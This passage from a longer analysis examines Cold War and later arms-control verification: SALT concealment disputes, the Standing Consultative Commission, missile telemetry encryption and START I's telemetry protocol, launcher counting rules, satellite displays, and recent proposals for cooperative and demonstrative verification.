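The Heritage Foundation proposed that whoever hid something should have to show that the concealment was lawful, so that the observer would not have to prove a motive. But SALT I gave nobody a right to inspect, so the only convincing proof would usually have been to take the cover off. In practice, the proposal comes close to judging concealment by its effect rather than its motive.

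A delegation agreement would face the same choice. A benefits agency that held back its software's instant refusals for nine days could say that it sends its mail in batches to save money, and that might be true. A claimant who had to prove otherwise would be no better placed than the Soviet analyst looking at a Minuteman shelter. A court might do better because it could order the agency to produce managers' emails about the delay, whereas neither superpower could demand such records from the other.

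### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The two governments created the commission by a memorandum in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commission met in Geneva and had held fifteen sessions by September 1979. It had no neutral member, and its job was to "consider" questions about compliance, with no power to rule on a complaint.

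The agreements let the parties raise questions about "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as possible violations. That phrase gave the United States a basis for objecting to Soviet covers without claiming that they broke the agreements.

SALT II would have made the commission more useful on concealment by adding "unintended impeding of verification" to its existing remit over unintended interference. A weather roof that happened to hide a silo would not have violated the general ban, because the concealment was not deliberate. The other side could still have raised it with the commission, and the builder could have changed the roof without admitting a violation.

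Before the United States raised a complaint in Geneva, intelligence analysts passed their findings to an interagency working group, and a more senior panel took up the important or contested cases. The president decided whether to raise each one. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected several intense events over the Soviet Union, and officials wondered whether Soviet lasers were interfering with it. Analysts concluded that the cause was probably large fires from broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation doubted this, citing a report in *Aviation Week* that the energy was far too great for a fire. But if the analysts were right, a quick public accusation would have been embarrassing.

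The commission's rules required it to meet in private, and neither commissioner could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this made the exchanges fairly candid, though he admitted it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal added that privacy let governments discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation. He thought officials should consider publishing the results once a discussion was over.

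The Pentagon paper forwarded by Connor acknowledges that the government had shared so little about compliance that it may have encouraged rumors and false allegations at home. The Soviet commissioner, by contrast, complained in January 1975 that details had appeared in the American press.

### Whether the ban was enforceable

Officials liked to cite a case about radar testing rather than concealment. In 1973 the United States began detecting a signal during Soviet missile tests that resembled that of the SA-5 radar, part of an air-defense system. The ABM Treaty forbade testing such a radar as part of a missile defense. The Americans raised the matter in the commission in February 1975 and did not detect the activity after that month. The Soviet delegates never admitted a violation and said the radar had been taking measurements for the test range.

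Graybeal considered this a good example of raising a sensitive issue without revealing intelligence sources. Heritage had been less impressed in 1978, the year before he testified, because the Soviet Union had run more than a dozen tests before the formal American complaint, enough to learn what it wanted. Both could be right, since the complaint seems to have stopped the tests, but only after the Soviet Union had learned from them. The United States was partly responsible for the delay. Analysts had connected the signal with missile flights by April 1974, ten months before anyone mentioned it to the Soviets, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the government raised such matters promptly.

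Both sides had a stake in this argument. Graybeal and Buchheim were defending a body they had helped run, at a hearing while the Senate was considering SALT II. Heritage was arguing that the treaty's verification could not be trusted. Heritage had the better case on the narrow legal point, because the 1972 clause gave the United States no way to make the Soviet Union uncover a submarine yard.

The officials' case looks better over a longer period, because several of the disputes led to precise wording in later treaties. The dispute over silo covers led to the shelter rule in SALT II. Moscow had also complained that the United States had not properly dismantled 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers, and SALT II stated that they did not count. Washington had worried that the Soviet Union might turn about 150 new launch-control silos into missile launchers. It closed the matter in 1977 after concluding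 that the silos were for launch control, as Moscow had said, and START I later banned converting them. The commission could not settle every dispute, but negotiators learned from its discussions where the old wording had failed.

The commission worked only while both governments wanted to use it. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis by Jerry Everard, describes its role as heavily downplayed during President Reagan's first term, from 1981 to 1985. Public allegations of Soviet cheating multiplied in those years, and Everard argues that they left the commission even less able to resolve the underlying disputes.

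## Missile telemetry, a signal the observed party could encrypt

Some of the public allegations against Moscow in the Reagan years concerned radio signals from missile tests. A test missile carries instruments that measure its performance, and it radios the measurements, known as telemetry, to its makers on the ground. American intelligence intercepted these signals. By 1978 the Soviet Union was encrypting some of them, and the two governments had to decide whether a country must let its rival read information it produces for its own use.

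### What telemetry showed

Telemetry includes a missile's speed, location and engine status, according to Bernard's *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (2016), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), which managed the American interception effort. For arms control, it was most useful for estimating a missile's throw-weight and the number of reentry vehicles it releases, neither of which a photograph of a silo can show. A reentry vehicle carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defenses.

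Analysts could estimate both from acceleration. An instrument on board records the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass, so anyone who knows the thrust can calculate the mass. Suppose the dispensing mechanism and its load weigh 2,000 kilograms, and it releases a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle. If the thrust stays the same, the recorded acceleration rises by about 11 percent. Burning fuel also makes a missile lighter, but gradually, whereas a release causes a sudden jump in acceleration.

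Several treaty limits depended on these figures. SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as "new" if its throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. For certain existing missiles with a single reentry vehicle, that vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, because a missile that could lift much more than its one warhead might quickly be converted to carry several.

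START I capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 metric tons. It also forbade testing a missile with more reentry vehicles than the treaty attributed to it. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the ban covered tests in which a missile only simulated releasing the extra vehicles. Observers would see nothing extra at the impact area after such a test, but the telemetry might show the dispensing mechanism's movements.

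### Listening to Soviet tests

Many Soviet test ranges lay deep inside the country, out of reach of American receivers. But the long-range missiles came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, and from 1967 the NSA listened to them with a large collection system on Shemya Island, Alaska. Navy aircraft flew from the same island. Ships with receivers sailed into the Pacific several times a year when the United States expected a test, and satellites also collected telemetry. In 1964 the Defense Department set up a center to alert all these listeners to coming tests, which they otherwise had trouble finding out about.

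Telemetry was hard to interpret even when nobody was trying to hide it. As Bernard explains, most telemetry signals carried many channels at once, and analysts had to work out which channel held which measurement and how the Soviet engineers had coded it. A column of numbers might be fuel pressure or acceleration.

Telemetry exists only because the missile's makers choose to measure and transmit it, whereas a silo is visible because it is large, whatever its owner wants. The makers can encrypt the signal and still read it themselves, since they have the key. They can also send it in a narrow beam toward their own receivers, or record it on board and transmit nothing, though they then lose the data if they cannot recover the recording. The computer logs of a benefits agency are more like telemetry than a silo, because the agency keeps them for its own purposes and could stop keeping them.

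### SALT II's compromise on encryption

*Time* magazine reported that during missile tests over the Pacific in July 1978 the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data its warheads transmitted. The general ban on deliberate concealment arguably covered this already, but it did not mention telemetry. American officials disagreed about how much to demand. According to a press clipping in CIA files, Moscow in October rejected a written understanding on which test data the parties could scramble. The agency's director, Stansfield Turner, then called for a total ban on encryption.

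Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sought something in between. In his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), sent after he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 22 December, he reported that the two could agree on a principle banning the denial of telemetry when that denial impedes verification. But Gromyko had not yet withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If that claim stood, the principle would forbid nothing. Gromyko suggested that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes.

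The next day Vance tried to apply the principle to an example. He told Gromyko that the practice used in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. His *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. This was weak support for a future complaint, because the two men had met mostly alone and without interpreters, and Gromyko's silence did not commit him to anything in writing.

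The Soviet Union encrypted data again that month, in a test of its heaviest ICBM, the SS-18. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press report in the CIA's files, notes that the test took place while Vance was meeting Gromyko. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, also from those files, reports that Washington told Moscow it would consider such concealment a violation once the new treaty applied.

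The final text, the Second Common Understanding to Article XV of SALT II, allows each party to transmit telemetry by various methods, "including its encryption", but forbids deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". A government could therefore encrypt data about a warhead's accuracy, for example, because the treaty did not limit accuracy, but not the data needed to check throw-weight.

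SALT II's clause on encrypting telemetry protected only information about what the treaty limited. An American negotiator who disliked the treaty calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalls that the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions the Americans wanted. He also calls the clause "meaningless", which goes too far, because some of the treaty's limits depended on throw-weight and reentry vehicles, and both were hard to check without telemetry.

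### Why a complaint could give away secrets

Encryption can hide what kind of data a signal carries. When a satellite photographs a shelter over a silo, an analyst at least knows which silo is hidden. An analyst who receives encrypted telemetry may not know whether it contains the acceleration data that SALT II protected or the accuracy data that it did not. To show a violation, the United States had to argue about the contents of messages it could not read.

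As with a net over a silo, a specific complaint would confirm that the concealment worked. A complaint about the acceleration channel would also show the Soviets that American analysts had previously identified and read that channel. The Soviets might then infer that the Americans could still read everything else. A vague complaint was safer but easier to deny.

*Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a *Washington Times* article, draws on a secret American report from 1984 to describe an exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission in the early 1980s. When asked why the Soviet Union had concealed data from a test of the SS-25, a new ICBM, a Soviet commissioner denied that it had. A Soviet official asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. They refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of their receivers.

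The Soviet request may have been an attempt to collect intelligence, as the American report suggests, but it was also reasonable. The treaty banned only encryption that impeded verification, so a government that denied impeding it would naturally ask what it was supposed to stop doing. The wording let Moscow make the request whether or not it was acting in good faith, and Washington had good reason to refuse in either case.

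A list of protected measurements, agreed in advance, would have helped. The parties could have named acceleration and release times without discussing what anyone's antennas could receive. But Moscow had turned down a similar written understanding in October 1978.

Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the Soviets, once they knew Americans were listening, could also use telemetry to mislead them. He complained that the United States had built its collection systems without taking this possibility seriously. Faking telemetry would have been harder than encrypting it, because Soviet engineers needed true data from the same test and the false readings would have had to match what American radars observed. But successful deception would have been more dangerous, because analysts would know when they couldn't read a signal but might not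 notice that it was false.

### The finding of a violation

A report that President Reagan sent Congress in January 1984 concluded that Soviet encryption violated SALT II (Reagan Library, 1984). But neither country had ratified the treaty. Until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify, each was bound not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. After that, the administration considered Soviet observance only a political commitment. The Soviet commissioner similarly said in Geneva that the two sides had "no strict obligations" to act in accordance with SALT II.

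The administration's main example was the SS-25, which it concluded was probably a second new type of missile, forbidden by SALT II. Moscow said the SS-25 was a version of an existing missile. The administration replied that, in that case, the missile broke the rule on reentry vehicles, because its reentry vehicle weighed less than half the throw-weight. It based this claim on "the one test for which data are available". That phrase supports the complaint about encryption, since a government with readable telemetry from several tests would presumably have used it. The phrase also revealed to Moscow that the Americans had usable data from one test and, apparently, no other.

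The secret report that Gertz described stated more categorically that no alternative source of data was normally available for the SS-25 and two other new missiles. Outsiders could not check this, because they would have needed the same information that Washington was withholding from Moscow. Reagan's officials also disliked SALT II, which gave them a reason to read the evidence harshly. Even so, the reliance on a single test suggests that encryption was a real obstacle to checking the limits.

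The Heritage Foundation argued that encryption also violated SALT I and the ABM Treaty, and grouped it with the alleged jamming of satellites as interference with verification. But encryption, unlike jamming, leaves the observer's receiver working, so the relevant rule was the separate ban on concealment.

A second message to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1985), reaffirmed the finding on encryption. It also dropped the word "probably" from the conclusion that the SS-25 was a forbidden new type.

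On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its nuclear forces on the SALT limits. His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), lists continued encryption "in a manner which impedes verification" alongside the deployment of the SS-25, the radar near Krasnoyarsk and the growth of Soviet forces. Encryption was part of the stated case but probably did not decide it. Reagan gave more attention to the SS-25 and called SALT II "fundamentally flawed" because it allowed both sides to build up their forces. He also noted that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had been ratified. The United States stayed within its terms for some months more, until it equipped a 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles.

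### START I's duty to supply telemetry

START I largely removed the need to argue about whether encryption impeded verification. Article X and a separate Telemetry Protocol set out what a party had to do each time it tested an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile:

1. It had to make measurements on board and broadcast all of them during the flight. It could choose what to measure, but it could not avoid handing over a recording by claiming that it had broadcast nothing.
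2. It could not deny the other party full access to the broadcast. The treaty named encryption, jamming, narrow beams and "encapsulation", which means recording data on board for later recovery.
3. It had to give the other party tapes of everything it had broadcast, along with a summary that identified any gaps and explained them where possible.
4. It had to supply "interpretive data", the information needed to make sense of the tapes.

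The treaty originally allowed 50 days for the tapes and interpretive data, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, also published by the Federation of American Scientists. The parties later extended the deadline to 65 days, the figure in the amended *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) published by the State Department.

The interpretive data supplied information that NSA analysts had once had to work out for themselves. The testing party described how it had arranged the digits into words and frames, and where each measurement sat in the frame. It had to identify only the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated, and when it released its reentry vehicles. It could leave other channels, such as one reporting a pump's temperature, unlabeled. This rule separated data that mattered for the treaty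 from data the other party did not need, a distinction SALT II had lacked.

The testing party also had to calculate the missile's acceleration at least five times a second throughout powered flight, to better than a tenth of a meter per second squared where possible. If it had made no relevant measurements, it had to provide an estimate from its engineers. This reduced the benefit of measuring less, though an estimate is easier to distort than a recording.

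Each side needed equipment that could play the other's tapes, so the protocol required each to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other acquire it. Under an annex reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the two countries agreed to deliver and install this equipment for each other at their own expense, with manuals that could be in the supplier's language.

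The exceptions were narrow. A party could encrypt or encapsulate data from the missile's front section, which includes the reentry vehicles, in no more than eleven tests a year. A test that used both methods counted as two. Encryption was allowed only for older missile types that had left service and for up to two tests a year of one current type, and it could begin only after the front section had separated from the rest of the missile. Encapsulation was generally limited to the part of reentry when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the vehicle and blocks radio signals. A party could not hide booster data by transmitting them from the reentry vehicle, where encryption was sometimes allowed.

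These rules avoided most of the earlier problem. Because each party had to hand over the complete recording, the other did not have to say which measurements its own antennas had missed. It could complain that a tape had a gap or was too poor to process, which revealed only the condition of the tape. The sender then had 30 days, later 45, to explain the fault or supply a better copy.

The broadcasts remained important as a check on the tapes. A government that handed over only recordings could have edited them, but because it also had to broadcast openly, the other side could compare the tapes with what it had intercepted. An accusation of forgery based on that comparison would still have revealed something about the accuser's receivers, so the old problem remained in such cases.

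Requiring the parties to supply data created more work than banning them from hiding it. They had to define formats, set deadlines and decide what counted as an adequate explanation. They kept revising these details in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START I's equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission. In the *Annex to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XVI* (1997), six years after the signing, the United States was still specifying which interpretive data it would include for measurements that took up more than one telemetry word.

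### The smaller exchange under New START

New START kept an exchange of telemetry but dropped the rule that it must cover every test. Each party had to exchange data on up to five launches a year. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the two governments agreed on one launch each for 2011. It accused American negotiators of giving in to Russian demands and of reducing telemetry from a means of verification to a "transparency measure".

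That description is fair, since data from one launch reveal little about a whole testing program. But under New START there was also less to verify with telemetry. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, whereas START I had counted a number attributed to the missile's type. Inspectors at a base could check the number on a missile more directly than an analyst could infer it from a test flight. Russia probably wanted a smaller exchange because it was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so full telemetry would have revealed more to the Americans than to the Russians.

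The narrower exchange therefore made sense as long as inspectors could visit the bases. Once inspections stopped, a few recordings of test flights could not show how many warheads the missiles in service carried. Now that New START has expired, no treaty requires either country to share telemetry, and both may encrypt all of it.

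## Limits written to be countable, and displays on request

Negotiators could also make verification easier by choosing what to limit. The main ceilings in SALT II (the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) covered missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, and heavy bombers. The treaty put no ceiling on the total number of warheads, although they were the main worry. It would have allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 from January 1981. No more than 1,320 of them could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

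### Why the limits applied to launchers

The treaty contains no explanation for the choice, but a launcher is much easier to count from orbit than a warhead, which sits under a nose cone or in a bunker. Morić and Korda describe an American Minuteman silo as about 80 feet deep and 25 feet wide. Digging one produced some 40,000 cubic feet of earth, which made a noticeable pile. A silo also stays where it is, and submarines and bombers come out of a small number of well-known buildings.

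SALT II counted weapons from the time they reached stages that a satellite could observe. A new submarine's missile tubes counted once it began sea trials, and a new bomber counted once it left the assembly shop. Neither side could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers or move existing ones. An analyst who found a new silo outside the test ranges therefore had evidence of a violation, even without knowing which missile would go into it.

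A limit on launchers does not cover spare missiles. If a crew could quickly load a second missile into a silo, the number of silos would understate what a country could fire. SALT II therefore banned systems for rapid reloading and allowed no more than one missile per launcher at launch sites. START I later defined rapid reloading of a silo as anything under 12 hours. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a heavy Soviet SS-18 took roughly that long.

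The bigger distortion came from counting launchers equally when they carried very different numbers of weapons. Under the ceiling of 1,320, a Minuteman III silo with three warheads, an SS-18 silo with ten and a bomber with twenty cruise missiles each counted as one. A government could add weapons without exceeding the ceiling by using larger missiles. By September 1990 the United States had 10,563 warheads on 2,246 missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had 10,271 on 2,500. These figures follow START I's counting rules and come from the American government's analysis of that treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

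Counting launchers was a compromise between what mattered and what the other side could see, and a delegation agreement would need a similar compromise over what to count.

### Type rules

A photograph of a silo cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so SALT II relied on type rules, which applied what observers learned about one weapon to every weapon of the same type. A single test could bring a whole type of launcher under the treaty's limit, and a single test with a missile that carried several separately aimed warheads put all launchers of that type in the multiple-warhead category. A missile type was also put in that category after one flight test with two or more such warheads, even if the missile had also flown with only one.

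An analyst thus had to identify the type of launcher and watch the test flights, but did not have to look inside each silo. The rule rested on the reasonable assumption that no government would depend on a multiple-warhead missile it had never tested with more than one warhead.

Rules that count launchers by type tend to overcount. A country that put single-warhead missiles into silos of a multiple-warhead type still used up part of its allowance of 1,320. SALT II counts all ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, toward the multiple-warhead total. Presumably some of those silos held single-warhead missiles but looked too much like the others for a satellite to tell them apart.

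This overcount worked against the country that owned the similar-looking silos, so that country had a reason to make the next ones look different. The treaty also required launchers built or converted after it took effect to look different from the outside depending on whether they were for multiple-warhead missiles, unless the work was already under way.

The rule had a similar effect on cruise missiles. If one missile of a type had flown more than 600 kilometers, every missile of that type counted as long-range. A country could avoid this for a shorter-range version by giving it a visibly different design.

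### Counting rules

A type rule puts a weapon into a category, while a counting rule assigns it an agreed number. SALT II limited long-range cruise missiles to an average of 28 for each bomber equipped to carry them. Satellites could not show how many missiles were inside a bomb bay, so the treaty counted every bomber of a type as carrying the most that any bomber of that type was equipped to carry on one mission. If one B-52 had fittings for 20 missiles and another of the same type had fittings for 12, both counted as carrying 20.

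Flight tests could also overstate how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three, so a count based on the tests would have more than doubled the force's apparent number of warheads. SALT II recorded both numbers, along with an American promise not to test or deploy the missile with more than three.

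START I developed these conventions into a full set of counting rules. The text in the US Department of State's *START Treaty* limits each side to 6,000 "warheads attributed" to its missiles and bombers. The American analysis describes a warhead under this treaty as a "unit of account", not a physical object. The treaty listed a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and counted every deployed silo as full, so neither side could reduce its total by saying that some silos were empty.

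A new type of missile was harder, because its owner might test it with few warheads and add more later. START I generally set a minimum, which the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the analysis illustrates with a missile that has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms:

1. Take 40 percent of the throw-weight, which gives 440 kilograms.
2. Divide by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type. If it weighs 100 kilograms, the result is 4.4.
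3. Round down to 4. The missile counts as carrying at least four warheads, even if it has only flown with one.

Reentry vehicles take up roughly half the throw-weight of a modern missile. The Soviet Union insisted on a figure of 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient, and it did not want to be counted as having warheads that those missiles could not carry.

The negotiators knowingly set the warhead counts for bombers too low. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to twenty, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each but could carry up to sixteen. This left up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons outside the count. A bomber armed only with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The totals were therefore a poor guide to how many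 weapons existed, but both governments knew the size of the error and accepted it.

Some errors were less predictable. START I treated a launch canister, the tube that holds a mobile missile, as containing a missile until the owner fired or removed the missile. It made an exception for canisters holding training models, which analysts could not distinguish from real missiles by satellite. The owner could keep these canisters anywhere, so an American analyst might see what looked like an undeclared missile at an undeclared site. According to the American analysis, the owner would then be expected to help resolve the question, perhaps by inviting the other side to visit.

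### Visible differences between bombers

A bomber can become a tanker or a patrol aircraft with little change on the outside. SALT II counted every airplane of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The difference had to be visible to national technical means and relate to what the airplane could do, so permanently closing the bomb bay might qualify, but new paint would not.

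The main example was 31 Soviet Myasishchev tankers, known in the West as Bisons. The Soviet Union had to make them distinguishable from bombers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Otherwise, they would have counted as bombers even if they never carried a bomb.

The test could also undercount, because it showed only what an airplane was capable of at the time of the satellite photograph, and a workshop might later reverse the change. SALT II also made exceptions, such as leaving out the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, simply by declaring it a different type in its current configuration.

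The treaty applied a weaker test to existing bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. They had to look different from those that did, but the difference did not have to affect what they could carry. Morić and Korda describe a current example. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a fin on each side of the fuselage that the non-nuclear version lacks. The fin is about 30 centimeters long, the width of a single pixel in the sharpest widely sold satellite images. It identifies a nuclear-capable bomber only if the owner puts fins on the right airplanes. START I dealt with this problem partly by requiring each side to exhibit its bomber variants to the other's inspectors.

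### Opening the roofs

Even a well-designed counting rule doesn't help if the weapon is indoors. A cooperative measure is an action by the observed country that makes outside observation easier. SALT II provided only that the parties "may take" such measures to make differences between airplanes visible. The INF Treaty made one cooperative measure compulsory.

That treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, but allowed the SS-25, a mobile ICBM whose first stage looked much the same. It gave American inspectors no right to visit SS-25 bases, so the Soviet Union could have hidden SS-20s in the garages there. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) explains that opening the garage roofs was meant to help American satellites check for this. Article XII(3) set out the procedure:

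1. The United States asked for a display and named the base.
2. Within six hours of the request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base and move the missiles on their launchers into the open.
3. It had to leave the roofs open and the missiles in place until twelve hours after it received the request.

The satellites therefore had at least six hours to take their pictures. The United States could make six requests per calendar year, for one base at a time. Both parties formally had this right, but only the Soviet Union had the relevant missiles. The arrangement was to last until a treaty on strategic weapons took effect, but for no more than three years.

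The United States could presumably time a request to suit its satellites' orbits. But the display was better at showing what was at the base than at proving that nothing had left it. Under New START, Russia had one hour to lock down the base after an inspection was announced. Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough to move mobile launchers out. Six hours would have allowed more launchers to leave, though they might also have been visible on the road.

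START I, signed in 1991, extended displays to more kinds of weapon but gave the host longer to prepare.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on display | Road-mobile ICBMs | Road-mobile ICBMs, rail-mobile ICBMs or heavy bombers |
| Latest start | 6 hours after the request | 12 hours after the request |
| Earliest end | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Requests | 6 per calendar year | 7 per year, with no more than 2 for the same location |

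The guaranteed viewing time was still six hours. A request for road-mobile missiles could cover up to a tenth of a country's deployed launchers, all at one base. The crews had to open the garage roofs and move the launchers fully or halfway out. The Federation of American Scientists' edition of the analysis points out that the garages therefore needed roofs that opened. For bombers, the host had to bring out every airplane at the chosen air base except those it could not easily move because of maintenance or operations, and it had to identify the exceptions within 12 hours.

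Displays showed an adversary where the weapons were, so START I let either side suspend them in a crisis by declaring an "operational dispersal" of its forces. The other side could also suspend displays, and the side that had not dispersed its forces got two extra display requests afterward.

START I also made the destruction of weapons observable. A launcher or bomber generally stayed in the count until its owner eliminated or converted it by an agreed procedure. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* lists separate procedures for submarine launchers, heavy bombers and whole facilities, and for weapons lost in accidents. Letters exchanged in July 1991 required the Soviet Union to destroy in the open the launch canisters for mobile missiles. The United States cut up retired B-52s at an air base in Arizona and left the pieces outside for Soviet, and later Russian, satellites to photograph.

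### Cooperative technical means

Two proposals from 2025 would revive displays for a period when inspections are politically infeasible. Morić and Korda call theirs "cooperative technical means". These measures would require a country to help its rival's satellites, not just leave them alone as the older non-interference clauses require.

Much of the proposal resembles START I's displays, but it would extend them to silos, submarines and warheads. The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door while a satellite passed over. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. To show how many warheads a missile had, a crew would uncover its front section and expose the reentry vehicles. The parties could avoid that display by adopting a counting rule for every type of missile, as New START did for bombers.

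Morić and Korda present the SALT agreements as a precedent and claim that both provided for short-notice inspections. Neither the Interim Agreement nor SALT II has an inspection clause, and Morić and Korda themselves go on to say that the two countries observed SALT II until 1986 without on-site inspections. Correcting the mistake makes the precedent closer to what they propose.

Morić and Korda acknowledge that a satellite cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape. If an image shows eight reentry vehicles on a missile, the missile has at most eight warheads, but some may be decoys. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host said was not nuclear. An upper limit is still useful for a treaty that sets a maximum, and a host would gain little by displaying decoys that counted against its own allowance. The greater danger is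 that the host might remove real warheads before the display, so Morić and Korda would reveal the chosen missile too late for the host to alter it.

Silos present a similar problem. A host could put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or cover the missile in a full one. Even without deception, an image may be unclear. One commercial image in their report shows a submarine with open hatches and five bumps inside, which could be missile canisters or seals against water. They think satellites with a resolution of about 10 centimeters could probably show whether a silo was loaded, given good weather and some help from the host, such as lights inside the silo or missile covers in distinctive colors.

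Morić and Korda concede that their system would at first be less likely than inspections to detect cheating, particularly on a small scale. They expect large-scale cheating to be difficult because it would require repeated deception under frequent observation. This is plausible for silos, which take time and heavy equipment to load, but less convincing for mobile launchers, whose total number they admit would remain uncertain.

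### Showing that a silo is empty

Under cooperative technical means, a rival chooses what to look at. Patton and Podvig, writing for UNIDIR, proposed "demonstrative verification" for a country without a treaty partner. The country would make a public commitment, publish a procedure for proving that it had kept the commitment, and carry out the procedure alone. Random numbers from a public source would replace the rival's choice.

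In their main example, a country has 300 silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. Every six months it would show that one of the other 200 was empty:

1. The country publishes the identifiers and locations of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and publishes a cryptographic hash of each entry. A hash works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders cannot read the entry from it, but if the country later reveals the entry, they can check that it has not changed.
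3. About a day before the demonstration, a public random source picks two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest a service run by the University of Chile, or the EuroMillions lottery.
4. The country reveals both entries, and a second random choice decides which silo it will open.

They argue that a day is too short to remove a missile secretly, because taking off the warheads and then lifting out the missile would each take at least several hours. But two operations of several hours each could fit into a day, so this suggests only that the country would have to work quickly. Their guarantee would be stronger if the draw took place closer to the opening or if satellites monitored the silos throughout.

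The random choice makes some kinds of cheating risky. Suppose the country keeps 150 missiles in its silos and falsely lists 50 of the loaded silos as empty. Each demonstration has a one-in-four chance of selecting a loaded silo. Over four demonstrations, the chance of selecting at least one is about 68 percent.

The cheater would be safer listing some empty silos twice. It could list its 150 empty silos and repeat 50 of them to reach 200, and any silo it had to open would really be empty. Patton and Podvig's draw picks two entries because that might expose a duplicate, but they acknowledge that the chance is small. In this example it is about 1 in 400 for each draw. They also argue that a country with 150 missiles would need 100 loading and unloading operations every six months to pass the test, but that is true only if its list is honest on the day of the demonstration.

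The procedure would reveal relatively little about where the missiles are. Patton and Podvig say that ten years of demonstrations would disclose 20 empty silos, but each draw reveals two entries, so the number could reach 40. The country would never have to say how many missiles it had, only that the number was within its limit.

Convincing outsiders that the open silo is empty may be the hardest part. Patton and Podvig note that existing satellite images of open silos rarely settle the question. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, but their images take more expertise to interpret. One alternative is to leave the door open for a long time, since a country would be unlikely to expose a missile and its warheads to the weather. Another is to paint a distinctive pattern on the ground nearby and then livestream the opening. A satellite could photograph the pattern days later to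 confirm that the video came from the right place.

Patton and Podvig suggest testing the method in one of the roughly 50 American silos believed to be empty. They would also test a simpler demonstration for stored warheads, in which a country puts heavy barriers with radar reflectors in front of the bunker doors. If the barriers stay put, the warheads have probably stayed inside. A cheater could move a barrier and put it back, and they say there is little documented evidence that radar satellites could detect a shift of a few millimeters.

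## Commercial satellites and open-source observers

The proposals to verify by satellite alone rely partly on commercial images. Anyone who can afford these images can use them to check a finding they doubt. Governments are often unwilling to publish what their own satellites record. In the last years of the INF Treaty, the United States accused Russia of a violation for more than four years before explaining the charge.

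### The secret evidence against the 9M729

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated it with a cruise missile. The announcement gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American officials had raised the matter with Moscow several times in 2013, and press reports dated their first suspicions to 2008.

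Washington gave Moscow the names of the companies that built the missile, Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis, and the coordinates of the tests. The public learned only that Washington had shared this kind of information. In late 2017 the United States released the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said it had a range of less than 500 kilometers.

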